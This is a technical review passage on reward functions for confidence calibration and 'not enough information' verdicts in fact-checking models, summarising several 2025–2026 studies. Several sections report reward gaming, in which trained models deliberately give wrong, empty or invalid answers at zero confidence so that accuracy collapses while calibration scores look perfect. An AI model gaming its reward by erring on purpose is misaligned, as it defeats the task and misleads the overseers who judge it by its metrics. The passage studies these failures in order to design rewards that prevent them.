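| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.21 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the Brier score alone, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with confidence 0, scores as well as one that is certain to be right, given with confidence 1. Both score better than any answer given with a confidence in between. Damani and colleagues used this reward to train a model that already answered well. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its calibration error and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00, because it had learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When they applied the same reward only to the analysis and the confidence, not the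 answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08.

Doubling the Brier term makes a deliberately wrong answer the better choice whenever p is below 0.5, which brings abstention back in another form. Answering "Unknown" at confidence 0 scores 0, as "I don't know" does under Chow's rule, and the threshold is the same as for λ = 1. A developer who chose confidence rewards to avoid the collapse into abstention could still cause it by weighting calibration too heavily.

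### Conditions for a reward that can't be gamed

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from this. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one, both smooth functions of the confidence. Honesty and best effort are both optimal exactly when three conditions hold:

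1. c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0 at every confidence c.
2. As c rises, f never falls and g never rises.
3. At confidences close to 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions make honest confidence the best choice, because a small move away from c = p does not raise the expected reward and a larger one can only lower it. The third ensures that becoming more accurate never lowers the expected reward of an honest model. That reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), and by the second condition this difference is smallest at low confidence, so it is never negative if it is not negative there.

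Under these conditions, honesty does at least as well as any other choice, though others may tie with it. The plain right-or-wrong reward also meets them, because it ignores confidence and so gives no reason to be honest or dishonest. If f is also strictly increasing and g strictly decreasing, honesty is the only best choice.

If the Brier term has weight k, then f(0) − g(0) = 1 − k, so the third condition fails for any k above 1. RLCR uses k = 1, which makes the difference zero and only just meets the condition. As a result, RLCR gives very little reward for improvement on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 under a right-or-wrong reward but only 0.0075 under RLCR.

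The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, fails the third condition at any weight. It gives ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the loss for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0. This problem goes away if the model can't state confidences too close to 0. Tan and colleagues had their models state whole numbers from 0 to 100 and mapped 0 to a confidence of 1/202. With a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, the third condition holds at every confidence above 1/203, and they saw no gaming.

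### Gaming in practice

Tan and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on two sets of maths problems (BigMath and DeepMath) and two versions of HotpotQA. In the second version, they removed two of the ten paragraphs, which may or may not have been needed to answer the question. The table gives the accuracy after training.

| Reward | BigMath | HotpotQA | DeepMath | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed |
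|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 67.4% | 65.7% | 42.4% | 42.0% |
| RLCR | 66.8% | 65.0% | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Point for right answers, doubled Brier score | 67.1% | 65.1% | 0.0% | 28.6% |
| Point for right answers, logarithmic score | 63.4% | 64.7% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled Brier score did almost no harm on two datasets, but it wiped out accuracy on another and cut it by a third on the fourth. A plausible explanation is that an answer with honestly stated confidence loses reward on average when its probability of being correct is below 0.50. With the logarithmic score, that threshold is about 0.65. A model trained only for accuracy gets about two thirds of the answers right on the two unharmed datasets and 42% on the other two. The condition for collapse under abstention penalties is similar, in that answering everything has to lose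 reward on average.

However, the incentive alone did not determine the outcome. On the hardest third of BigMath, where about 32% of answers were right, the model kept trying even though giving up would have brought more reward under the doubled Brier score. In a toy test by Damani and colleagues, where a model had to predict the next draw from five options, the logarithmic score led it to give an invalid answer at confidence 0 nearly every time. The same reward led to no gaming on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%.

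Calibration measures can make a model that games its reward by answering wrongly look better than one that doesn't. On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, the model trained with the logarithmic score had a calibration error of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.97. The RLCR model did worse on both measures, at 0.06 and 0.75, but answered more than four times as many questions correctly. Deliberate errors are easy to predict, so developers should also check accuracy when they judge a confidence reward, preferably on the hardest questions, where the proportional loss of accuracy was greatest in this test.

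### Rewards that lean towards caution

RLCR punishes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but a fact-checking service may consider overconfidence worse. Tan and colleagues ordered a range of ungameable rewards by which error they punish more. The range starts with the right-or-wrong reward, which punishes neither. It continues with rewards that punish underconfidence more, then RLCR, then rewards that punish overconfidence increasingly heavily. The last reward, called the Brier-log hybrid, gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence.

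For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, misstating the confidence by 0.2 costs these amounts on average:

| Reward | Stating 0.9 | Stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4, a lenient reward | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

In training, the ends of the range differed as predicted, but the middle showed no clear order. The next table gives average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. The first three columns are for Qwen 2.5 (3B) and the last is for Qwen 3 (4B).

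| Reward | BigMath | HotpotQA | Paragraphs removed | Paragraphs removed, Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 32 | 33 | 55 | 38 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 21 |
| RLCR | 2 | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1 | 11 | 5 | 18 |

With Qwen 3, the hybrid left the model slightly more overconfident than RLCR did, although it penalizes overconfidence more. So scoring confidence at all mattered much more than the exact shape of the score. The hybrid can also reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, it lowered Qwen 2.5's from 42% to 26%, even though it gives no incentive to err on purpose. This is possibly because it gives little reward for effort on hard questions. An answer with a 20% chance of being right and honestly stated confidence earns an average of 0.02 under the hybrid, 0.04 under RLCR and 0.20 under the right-or-wrong reward. A developer who wants more caution would probably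 do better to train with RLCR and raise the confidence threshold when the model is in use.

### Confidence when the evidence is missing

The test with removed paragraphs comes closest to the problem of insufficient evidence. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with only one, and a third with neither. The prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge, so they could still answer some of the last group correctly. The table compares average confidence with accuracy.

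| Model and reward | Both there: confidence / accuracy | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3B), right-or-wrong | 99% / 63% | 97% / 43% | 94% / 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B), RLCR | 63% / 63% | 46% / 42% | 34% / 20% |
| Qwen 3 (4B), before training | 95% / 54% | 73% / 29% | 57% / 11% |
| Qwen 3 (4B), right-or-wrong | 94% / 67% | 80% / 43% | 70% / 21% |
| Qwen 3 (4B), RLCR | 79% / 66% | 54% / 40% | 38% / 19% |

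After right-or-wrong training, Qwen 2.5's confidence barely changed when the relevant passages were removed. After RLCR, removing them cut its confidence by almost half, which is strong evidence that the reward taught the model to account for missing passages. But both RLCR models were still most overconfident on questions missing both paragraphs, by 14 and 19 points. Unfamiliarity can't be the reason, because a third of their training questions also lacked both paragraphs. Pooling all the questions hides this weakness, since Qwen 2.5's calibration error after RLCR is 0.06 overall but 0.14 when both paragraphs are missing.

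Tan and colleagues leave open whether a question-answering model should respond to a question the evidence does not settle by stating "not enough information" (NEI) with 100% confidence or by guessing with a confidence near 0. Their graders would mark the first response wrong, and RLCR would then subtract a full point. Claim verification removes this conflict because NEI is one of the labels. A verifier that is certain the evidence does not settle the claim can answer NEI with a confidence of 1 and earn the full reward.

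A single stated confidence still does not show how the remaining probability is split between the other two labels. For a service that penalises some errors more than others, the verifier would need to state a probability for each label, and the reward would need to score all three.

### Averaging over every threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward from Chow's rule. They first tried Explicit Risk Thresholding, the method mentioned earlier, but the model hardly responded to the confidence target in its prompt and declined too often when the target was 0 and any guess was worth making. They blamed noise from the constantly changing targets and removed the targets from the prompt.

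In their replacement, the model answers and states a confidence c, and the reward works out what would have happened at every threshold t from 0 to 1. Where t is below c, the answer counts as given and earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong. Where t is above c, the model counts as having abstained and earns 2t − 1. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right is above t. The reward is the average over all thresholds:

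- right answer: c + (c − c²) = 1 − (1 − c)²
- wrong answer: −c + (c − c²) = −c²

RLCR's reward trains a model to follow Chow's rule at every penalty at once, with equal weight on each threshold. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that every ungameable reward is a weighted average of threshold payoffs, plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. Developers who expect to use thresholds between 0.5 and 0.8 could give that range more weight. Wu and colleagues tried putting more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a logarithmic reward with the confidence clipped away from those two values.

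They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems. Their main measure is the ratio of right to wrong answers, computed over all thresholds and compared with the same model's ratio when it answers everything. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for the small model and 0.207 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, selective answering multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 and 1.2. Because the measure compares each model with itself, the small model's larger improvement does not mean that it gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5. A weaker model also has more errors to remove.

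Without any training on factual questions, the small model had about the same calibration error on SimpleQA as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025. The comparison is hard to interpret because the small model was much less accurate, so it could also have had a small error by stating low confidence every time.

Wu and colleagues also trained the model to state a confidence for each step of its written solution, so that a reader sees the whole solution with the doubtful steps highlighted. The training labels marked only the final answer as right or wrong. The improvement on the same measure was 0.183, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was much smaller than the model's gain from withholding whole answers. A verifier could similarly highlight the one doubtful link in a chain of evidence, such as which country Alder is in.

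### What confidence training teaches

These experiments suggest that learned confidence transfers to new subjects to some extent, but they do not show what the model has learned. It might have learned to estimate whether its answer is right, or to report how strongly it prefers that answer to the alternatives. Reporting the strength of a preference is useful only if strongly preferred answers tend to be correct.

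Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, separated these two possibilities. They trained ten open-weights models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering. Because the models chose directly among fixed options, without reasoning, the researchers could read two quantities from the output probabilities. Accuracy is the probability on the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

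consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the three others. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. It would state a confidence near 0.01 if it had learned to estimate its accuracy, and near 0.88 if it had learned to report its consistency.

Before training, stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics kept out of training, which is a very good result by the usual standard. But the trained confidence correlated with different quantities on different questions. The table gives these correlations for Qwen3.5-9B, one of the ten models.

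| Trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test questions were of a new type but closely resembled the training questions. The medical ones came from different specialties. On many medical questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, its confidence was high, and it never went below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing.

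The same pattern appeared across the ten models. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence tracked consistency. Confidence began to track consistency early in training. It came to track accuracy later, and only on topics close to the training data. Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned how well they do on familiar topics, much as an outside observer could, and that on other topics they can only go by how consistent their own answers are.

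The models were all small, and they learned through an added output layer from a direct measure of their error, not from a reward. A model that reasons before stating its confidence might notice errors that these models could not. Still, RLCR's scores fit the pattern, with a calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on other datasets. Training with a reward does not guarantee that the skill a model learns will generalise better.

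A gap in the evidence is dangerous when a verifier consistently overlooks it. The placeholder-trained verifier gave *supported* a probability of 0.981 on an incomplete HoVer chain, so its verdicts there would be highly consistent. If confidence training covered only near-miss packets, a verifier like that could keep stating high confidence on incomplete chains. Training on a mix of kinds of insufficient evidence should improve confidence as it did verdicts, though nobody has tested this. A test could leave one kind of gap out of confidence training and measure calibration on that kind alone.

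## What reward training has done to fact-checking models

A few groups have used rewards to train verifiers, with "not enough information" (NEI) as one of the graded verdicts. None of them varied only the penalty for wrong definite verdicts and measured the effect on NEI verdicts, so most of the evidence about that effect is indirect. It comes from working out which verdicts each reward favours and comparing that with how the trained models behaved.

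### A reward for verdicts with evidence

In Veri-R1, a model searches for evidence, reasons about what it finds, then gives a verdict and lists the passages that justify it. He and colleagues used GRPO to train the searching, the reasoning and the verdict together, with one reward at the end:

R = 2w × (1 if the label is right, otherwise 0) + evidence + format

- The weight w is 1 for a right NEI verdict. For a right definite verdict, it is 1 if the model listed all the reference evidence, 0.5 if it listed more than half, and 0 otherwise.
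- The evidence term is the number of passages in both the model's list and the reference list, divided by the number in either.
- The format term is 1 if the output follows the rules.

None of these terms is negative, but the weight works like a penalty on definite verdicts without proof. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to *supported* and 0.4 to NEI. If the claim is supported, the model finds all the evidence half the time and otherwise misses it. Answering *supported* then earns an average label reward of 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, while answering NEI earns 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, even though NEI is the less probable verdict.

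More generally, let e be the chance of finding all the evidence for a supported claim. If *refuted* is ruled out and there is no partial credit, *supported* earns more than NEI only when its probability is above 1/(1 + e). An explicit penalty of λ = 1/e − 1 for wrong definite verdicts, with no penalty for a wrong NEI (μ = 0), gives the same threshold. Lowering e from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the equivalent λ from 1 to 3 and the threshold from 0.67 to 0.80. A model that can tell whether its search succeeded does best by answering as a fact-checker should, with *supported* when it has the evidence and NEI when it doesn't.

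The half credit works against this. He and colleagues added it because full label rewards would otherwise be rare. In the example about Acme's founder, a model that finds two of the three passages but not the one placing Alder in France should answer NEI. But if the reference label is *supported*, NEI earns a label reward of 0 and *supported* earns 1, so the model can gain by filling the gap from memory.

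### NEI before and after Veri-R1

He and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter chat models, one Qwen and one Llama, on claims from the FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER datasets, which often need several facts from Wikipedia to check. They kept only claims for which GPT-4o had given the right label and exactly the right evidence, about 70% of the pool, so the models trained on relatively clear cases.

The table shows the share of claims labeled correctly before and after training. The figures for definite labels can be calculated from the overall accuracy because the three labels are equally common in these test sets. This assumes that an NEI answer counted as correct whenever its label was right.

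| Test set | Qwen: NEI | Qwen: definite | Llama: NEI | Llama: definite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 40.5% → 45.2% | 54% → 69% | 36.1% → 32.0% | 44% → 64% |
| EX-FEVER | 41.8% → 66.9% | 43% → 58% | 42.6% → 52.1% | 35% → 63% |
| FEVER | 50.3% → 55.0% | 69% → 77% | 32.3% → 34.7% | 65% → 85% |
| SciFact | 63.7% → 90.3% | 50% → 50% | 42.2% → 74.3% | 50% → 63% |

NEI recall and accuracy on definite labels each rose in seven of the eight comparisons, so the models did not simply shift their verdicts towards NEI. But the gains in NEI recall varied widely, and were small or negative on FEVER and FEVEROUS. On both datasets, the Llama model still missed about two thirds of the unresolved claims after training.

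Qwen's 90.3% on SciFact is less impressive given that the model still mislabeled half of the claims that the evidence settles. If all those errors were NEI verdicts, fewer than half of its NEI verdicts would be right. Precision for each class would show the actual share, but the SciFact results include only recall.

The reward also made it attractive to answer NEI to every claim. A model that did so would earn the full label reward on a third of a balanced set. After training, Qwen met the conditions for the full label reward on 32.5% of EX-FEVER claims and 36.3% of FEVEROUS claims, and Llama on 30.3% and 26.3%. Partial credit would raise these figures somewhat, but always answering NEI would clearly have been competitive. Even so, the models kept giving definite verdicts. One possible reason is that the evidence term rewards listing the right passages whatever the verdict, so training still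 encouraged the models to search well. A model that finds the evidence can then earn more from a definite verdict.

### Was the implied penalty responsible?

He and colleagues argue that recognising NEI depends less on a model's size than on training that penalises overconfident answers without proof, but their experiments do not isolate the effect of such a penalty. They report two ablations (runs with one part of the method removed). Without the evidence term, the Qwen model's evidence score rose for about 40 training steps and then fell. Without the weight w, both models gave the right label with all the evidence less often, and Qwen's evidence lists became much less complete after about 60 steps. They do not report how NEI verdicts changed in either ablation.

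He et al. come closer with a comparison made for another purpose, in which they also trained both models with the same reward on prompts that already contained the evidence, then tested them with search. NEI recall fell in six of the eight comparisons. For Qwen on FEVER, it fell from 50.3% to 43.7%, whereas training with search raised it to 55.0%. When the evidence is already in the prompt, a model can usually list all of it, so e is close to 1 and the implied λ is close to 0.

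The results on the two training datasets also fit this explanation. When the trained models gave a correct definite verdict on EX-FEVER, they listed all the reference evidence only 26% (Qwen) and 31% (Llama) of the time, compared with 46% and 37% on FEVEROUS. The implied penalty was therefore probably larger on EX-FEVER, where NEI recall rose by 25 and 9.5 points. On FEVEROUS, it rose by 5 points for Qwen and fell by 4 for Llama. But the models trained without search had also never practised searching, and the two datasets differ in many other ways, so the penalty is only a plausible cause.

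The evidence on size is weaker. He and colleagues write that the larger model in each family recognised fewer NEI claims. This is true of the untrained Qwen models, but not of the Llama models in the class results:

| Untrained model | FEVEROUS | EX-FEVER | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.5% | 41.8% | 50.3% | 63.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 23.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3B | 36.1% | 42.6% | 32.3% | 42.2% |
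| Llama 8B | 39.1% | 49.4% | 33.7% | 43.0% |

The larger Llama did at least as well on all four datasets, but it belongs to a slightly earlier release, so size is not the only difference. In the fixed-packet experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, the larger Qwen answered NEI more often than the smaller one. Size doesn't have a consistent effect on NEI in models this small.

Measuring the effect of a penalty requires two training runs that differ only in the penalty's weight, λ. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports such a pair for a model that judges whether computer programs are correct. The model was penalized for accepting programs that the reference judged incorrect. On hard programming problems, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increased the precision of "accepted" verdicts from 77.8% to 81.0% but reduced recall from 76.7% to 62.9%. For every 100 correct programs in the test, the model wrongly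 accepted about 7 fewer programs and rightly accepted about 14 fewer. This is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does at least about twice as much harm as a right one does good. The final model uses λ = 0.

Code judging has no equivalent of NEI, but the same design would suit a verifier. A developer could train one model with λ = 0 and another with λ = 1, keep everything else the same, and compare precision and recall for all three verdicts.

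### Penalising unwarranted NEI

Veri-R1's reward treats a wrong NEI no worse than any other wrong label, and its weight applies only to definite verdicts. A developer has tried a reward that leans the other way, in a small, unreviewed experiment on OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-20b. The model read a claim and some evidence, then gave one of the three verdicts with a confidence c. GRPO used the sum of seven terms:

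| What the term scores | Reward |
|---|---|
| The verdict | +2 if right, −1 if wrong |
| The probability p of the right label | 0.1 × log p |
| Stated confidence | −0.25 × (c − outcome)² |
| The gap between c and the probability of the chosen label | −0.15 × the gap |
| NEI on a claim that the evidence settles | −2 |
| A verdict other than the model's most probable label | −0.25 |
| Badly formatted output | −0.25 |

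An unwarranted NEI loses 3 points in all, 1 for being wrong and 2 for being an unwarranted NEI. Let n be the probability that NEI is right, and suppose only one definite verdict competes with it. Counting only the terms for the verdict and for unwarranted NEI, the expected rewards are

- NEI: 2n − 3(1 − n) = 5n − 3
- definite verdict: 2(1 − n) − n = 2 − 3n

These are equal at n = 0.625, so the model should give a definite verdict even when it thinks there is a 60% chance that the evidence is insufficient. Without the extra penalty, NEI would earn 3n − 1 and the break-even point would be 0.5. In the notation used earlier, with a right answer scaled to 1, λ is 0.5 and μ is 1.5. The developer added the extra penalty to stop the model from collapsing into NEI, and the model did not collapse.

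The developer trained one copy of the model on 1,000 FEVER claims and another on 1,020 claims drawn equally from FEVER, VitaminC and Climate-FEVER, a set of real-world claims about the climate. Each test used 1,000 other claims.

| Test set | NEI recall after FEVER training | NEI recall after mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | +14.9 points | +29.3 points |
| VitaminC | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| Climate-FEVER | −0.2 | +0.2 |

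Recall for "not enough information" (NEI) rose substantially on FEVER although the reward discouraged that verdict. A bias in the reward therefore does not by itself determine how often a trained model answers NEI, because the model can still get a higher reward by giving NEI when it is correct. No change in accuracy or macro-F1 on the other two datasets was statistically significant.

The developer concluded that this kind of training works only on the subject it covers. That doesn't explain the second column, because the mixed training included 340 claims each from VitaminC and Climate-FEVER. The packets may explain it better, since FEVER has no annotated evidence for its NEI claims, while the other two datasets attach real passages to theirs. The model may have learned an easy sign of missing evidence, much as encoders trained on placeholders did in the NEI-CAP tests. The mixed set also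 had equal numbers of each label, which may be why it helped more on FEVER despite having only a third as many FEVER claims.

Training improved the models' confidence scores very little. On FEVER, the AUROC was 0.430 before training, 0.478 after FEVER training and 0.430 after mixed training. All three are below 0.5, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher confidence than right ones. After mixed training, accuracy was 79.7% and the Brier score was 0.257. Giving every verdict a confidence of 0.797 would have produced a better (lower) Brier score of 0.162.

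The confidence term is a properly shaped score, and its weight is only 0.25, while right and wrong verdicts differ by 3 points, so the model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong verdict. The weak result may come from the developer's low sampling temperature (0.2), which makes the eight responses to each claim nearly identical and so gave GRPO few different confidences to compare. The training was also short, at 160 steps. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against confidence rewards for verifiers, but it is the only one of these experiments to train a three-way verifier with such a reward and measure the result.

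### What a right-or-wrong reward does to a rare verdict

When the three labels are equally common, a verifier that never predicts "not enough information" (NEI) loses a third of the reward. The labels of real claims are much less balanced, so rewarding only correct verdicts can train a verifier to predict NEI too rarely even as its accuracy rises.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to check claims by searching the open web. The model chooses among *supported*, *refuted*, NEI and conflicting evidence. It first imitated 4,361 examples of searching and reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had reviewed step by step. The researchers then used GRPO on claims that the model had got wrong at least once in three attempts. A right verdict earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, with small bonuses for correct formatting and, in some versions, for efficient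 searching. These are the results on AVeriTeC and on ClaimPlus, a set of 160 recent claims:

| Training | AVeriTeC: accuracy / macro-F1 | ClaimPlus: accuracy / macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 66.2 / 46.5 | 62.5 / 53.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 71.6 / 37.8 | 52.5 / 35.8 |
| GRPO with label weights | 74.0 / 41.4 | 58.8 / 40.9 |
| GRPO with label weights and search bonus | 75.4 / 52.2 | 65.6 / 62.2 |

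On AVeriTeC, plain GRPO raised accuracy by 5 points and lowered macro-F1 by 9. This pattern usually means a model has improved on common labels and worsened on rare ones. The label weights are meant to counter this. After GRPO computes the advantages for a group of answers, the program multiplies them by 1.5 if the reference label is NEI, by 1.2 if it is conflicting evidence, and by 1 otherwise.

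The weight changes the balance between claims that look alike to the model, but not which answer GRPO prefers on any one claim. Suppose a share n of these claims are NEI and the rest are supported. The push towards NEI is proportional to 1.5n and the push towards *supported* to 1 − n, so training favours NEI once n is above 0.4. A λ of 0.5 with μ = 0 would give the same threshold. The weight can't help on a claim where none of the sampled answers is NEI, so it has to act before the model stops producing NEI answers. Wang and colleagues show that the advantages on NEI claims shrank almost to 0 without the weights but not with them.

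The full method still had a very uneven effect on NEI.

| Test set | NEI recall: imitation only → full method | NEI precision: imitation only → full method |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 12.7% → 11.4% | 9.4% → 57.4% |
| Climate-FEVER | 11.3% → 5.7% | 35.7% → 82.7% |
| ClaimPlus | 24.3% → 53.9% | 59.7% → 87.9% |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 26.1% → 39.8% | 77.0% → 83.3% |

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of NEI verdicts for each true NEI claim. On AVeriTeC, this ratio fell from 1.35 to 0.20 after GRPO. The model used NEI about a seventh as often but found roughly the same share of unresolved claims, so training had removed unwarranted NEI verdicts. On ClaimPlus and HealthFC, both recall and precision improved, but the ClaimPlus result is based on at most 21 NEI claims.

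Some of the missed NEI claims may not be errors. Climate-FEVER's labels depend on five Wikipedia passages per claim, and a model that can search the whole web could find evidence those passages lack. Wang and colleagues left SciFact's NEI claims out of training and testing for this reason, but kept Climate-FEVER's. NEI examples were also scarce in the training data, making up only 556 of 7,483. All 556 came from AVeriTeC, whose training set has just 282 NEI claims, so many must have been repeats.

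Similar behaviour could easily go unnoticed in other work. In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen models on AVeriTeC with 1 point for a right verdict and further rewards for asking and answering questions similar to the annotators'. The trained models were right on 69% to 70% of claims, and accuracy varied by only 1.5 points between the 3B and 8B models. Models trained with the verdict reward alone were right on 63% to 66%, only 2 to 5 points better than answering *refuted* every time. Yang and colleagues report no results by label, so their models may never have answered NEI.

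Training can also reward NEI according to the evidence instead of the reference label. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes GRPO training in which one version earns extra reward for abstaining when a separate model judges the evidence to be weak. This could correctly reward NEI after a failed search, even if annotators had found evidence that settles the claim. However, the verifier then depends on the other model's judgement.

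The 311 training claims in that study contain a misleading cue, probably on purpose, since the study is about models that rely on a source's reputation. Every claim with a low-trust source is refuted, and every NEI claim has only high-trust sources. A verifier could learn that an untrustworthy source rules out NEI. A reward alone cannot correct this rule if the training claims never contradict it.

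### Training a moderator out of neutral verdicts

Models can also give NEI verdicts too often. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DebateCV, a system in which one language model argues for a claim, another argues against it, and a third, the moderator, gives the verdict. An untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters was a poor moderator because it tended to choose NEI or "conflicting evidence" even when the evidence was decisive, possibly to avoid contradicting either side.

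The researchers trained the moderator on debates about AVeriTeC's training claims. It first learned to imitate its own responses from the 2,148 debates where its verdict had been right. For the other 920, another model wrote a justification for the right verdict, and direct preference optimisation made the moderator more likely to produce that response and less likely to produce its original one. This method uses no numerical penalty. The table gives results with retrieved evidence. Its last two columns show how often each system gave a neutral verdict to a claim with a different label.

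| System | Accuracy | Wrongly NEI | Wrongly conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without a debate | 45.6% | 4.5% | 12.6% |
| Debate, untrained moderator | 53.4% | 9.4% | 26.2% |
| Debate, trained moderator | 72.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Training clearly stopped the drift to neutral verdicts. It may also have made the moderator too reluctant to give them. The reported rates cannot rule this out, because a moderator that never gave a neutral verdict would have a rate of 0 in both columns, and He, Li and colleagues do not report how many of the true NEI claims the trained moderator recognised.

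The test without evidence is a stronger reason for concern. NEI is the right answer to every claim in that test, but the trained moderator matched the reference label on 65.0% of claims, up from 46.0% before training. If NEI and conflicting claims are as rare in the test set as in AVeriTeC's training set (about 16%), the moderator must have given a definite verdict on at least 49% of claims with no evidence. Most of the increase came from the preference stage, since the moderator scored 46.8% after imitation alone. Rewarding agreement with AVeriTeC's labels, most of which are definite, evidently taught the model to give definite verdicts without teaching it to withhold them when the evidence is insufficient.

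A better training set would pair each debate with a second debate on the same claim that lacks the decisive evidence and is labelled "not enough information". Training could then reward the moderator for a definite verdict only when the evidence supports one.

### Verifiers with two verdicts

Many verifiers have no separate NEI verdict, so we can learn little from their results about whether rewards help a model distinguish missing evidence from contradiction. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to label claims "supported" or "not supported", using the second label for both refuted and unresolved claims. Training the model to imitate written reasoning brought its balanced accuracy (the average of its recall on the two labels) to 78.1%. GRPO with a reward for format and accuracy reached only 74.2% when applied to a model trained by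 imitation. When applied to the original model, it lowered balanced accuracy from 55.7% to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

After GRPO, the model often answered "supported" when a claim merely reused phrases from the document, even though the accuracy reward gave extra weight to the rarer label. On near-miss packets, this shortcut would lead the model to label many hard "not enough information" (NEI) cases as supported.

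Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, also use two verdicts, and they include stated confidence in the reward. Their 3-billion-parameter model earns points for matching parts of the claim to parts of the source, for its reasoning steps, for format, for the label and for naming the kind of error. A calibration term then adds 0.15c for a right label and subtracts 0.10c for a wrong one, where c is the confidence. If the label has probability p of being right, the expected value of this term is

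0.15pc − 0.10(1 − p)c = c(0.25p − 0.10)

If a verdict's probability of being correct, p, is above 0.4, the average reward from this term is highest when the stated confidence, c, is 1. With two labels, the more probable one always has a p of at least 0.5, so the model earns the most by stating full confidence in every verdict. At p = 0.6, stating 1 earns 0.05 on average, while stating the honest 0.6 earns 0.03. The term therefore encourages overconfidence, even though it subtracts points for confident errors. Subtracting the Brier score, as in RLCR, would make stating a confidence equal to p the best choice.

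Yuan and colleagues found that training with a plain right-or-wrong reward made no progress in 350 steps, partly because 28% of the initial responses had unreadable formatting and received no reward. With a more detailed reward that also scores reasoning, macro-F1 rose from 64.9 to 69.0 on a test of whether sources support claims. The detailed reward gives about 0.63 points to a response with good reasoning and the wrong label, and about 0.28 to one with the right label and poor reasoning. The same approach could reward a three-way verifier for correctly describing what the evidence lacks, if its training examples record this.
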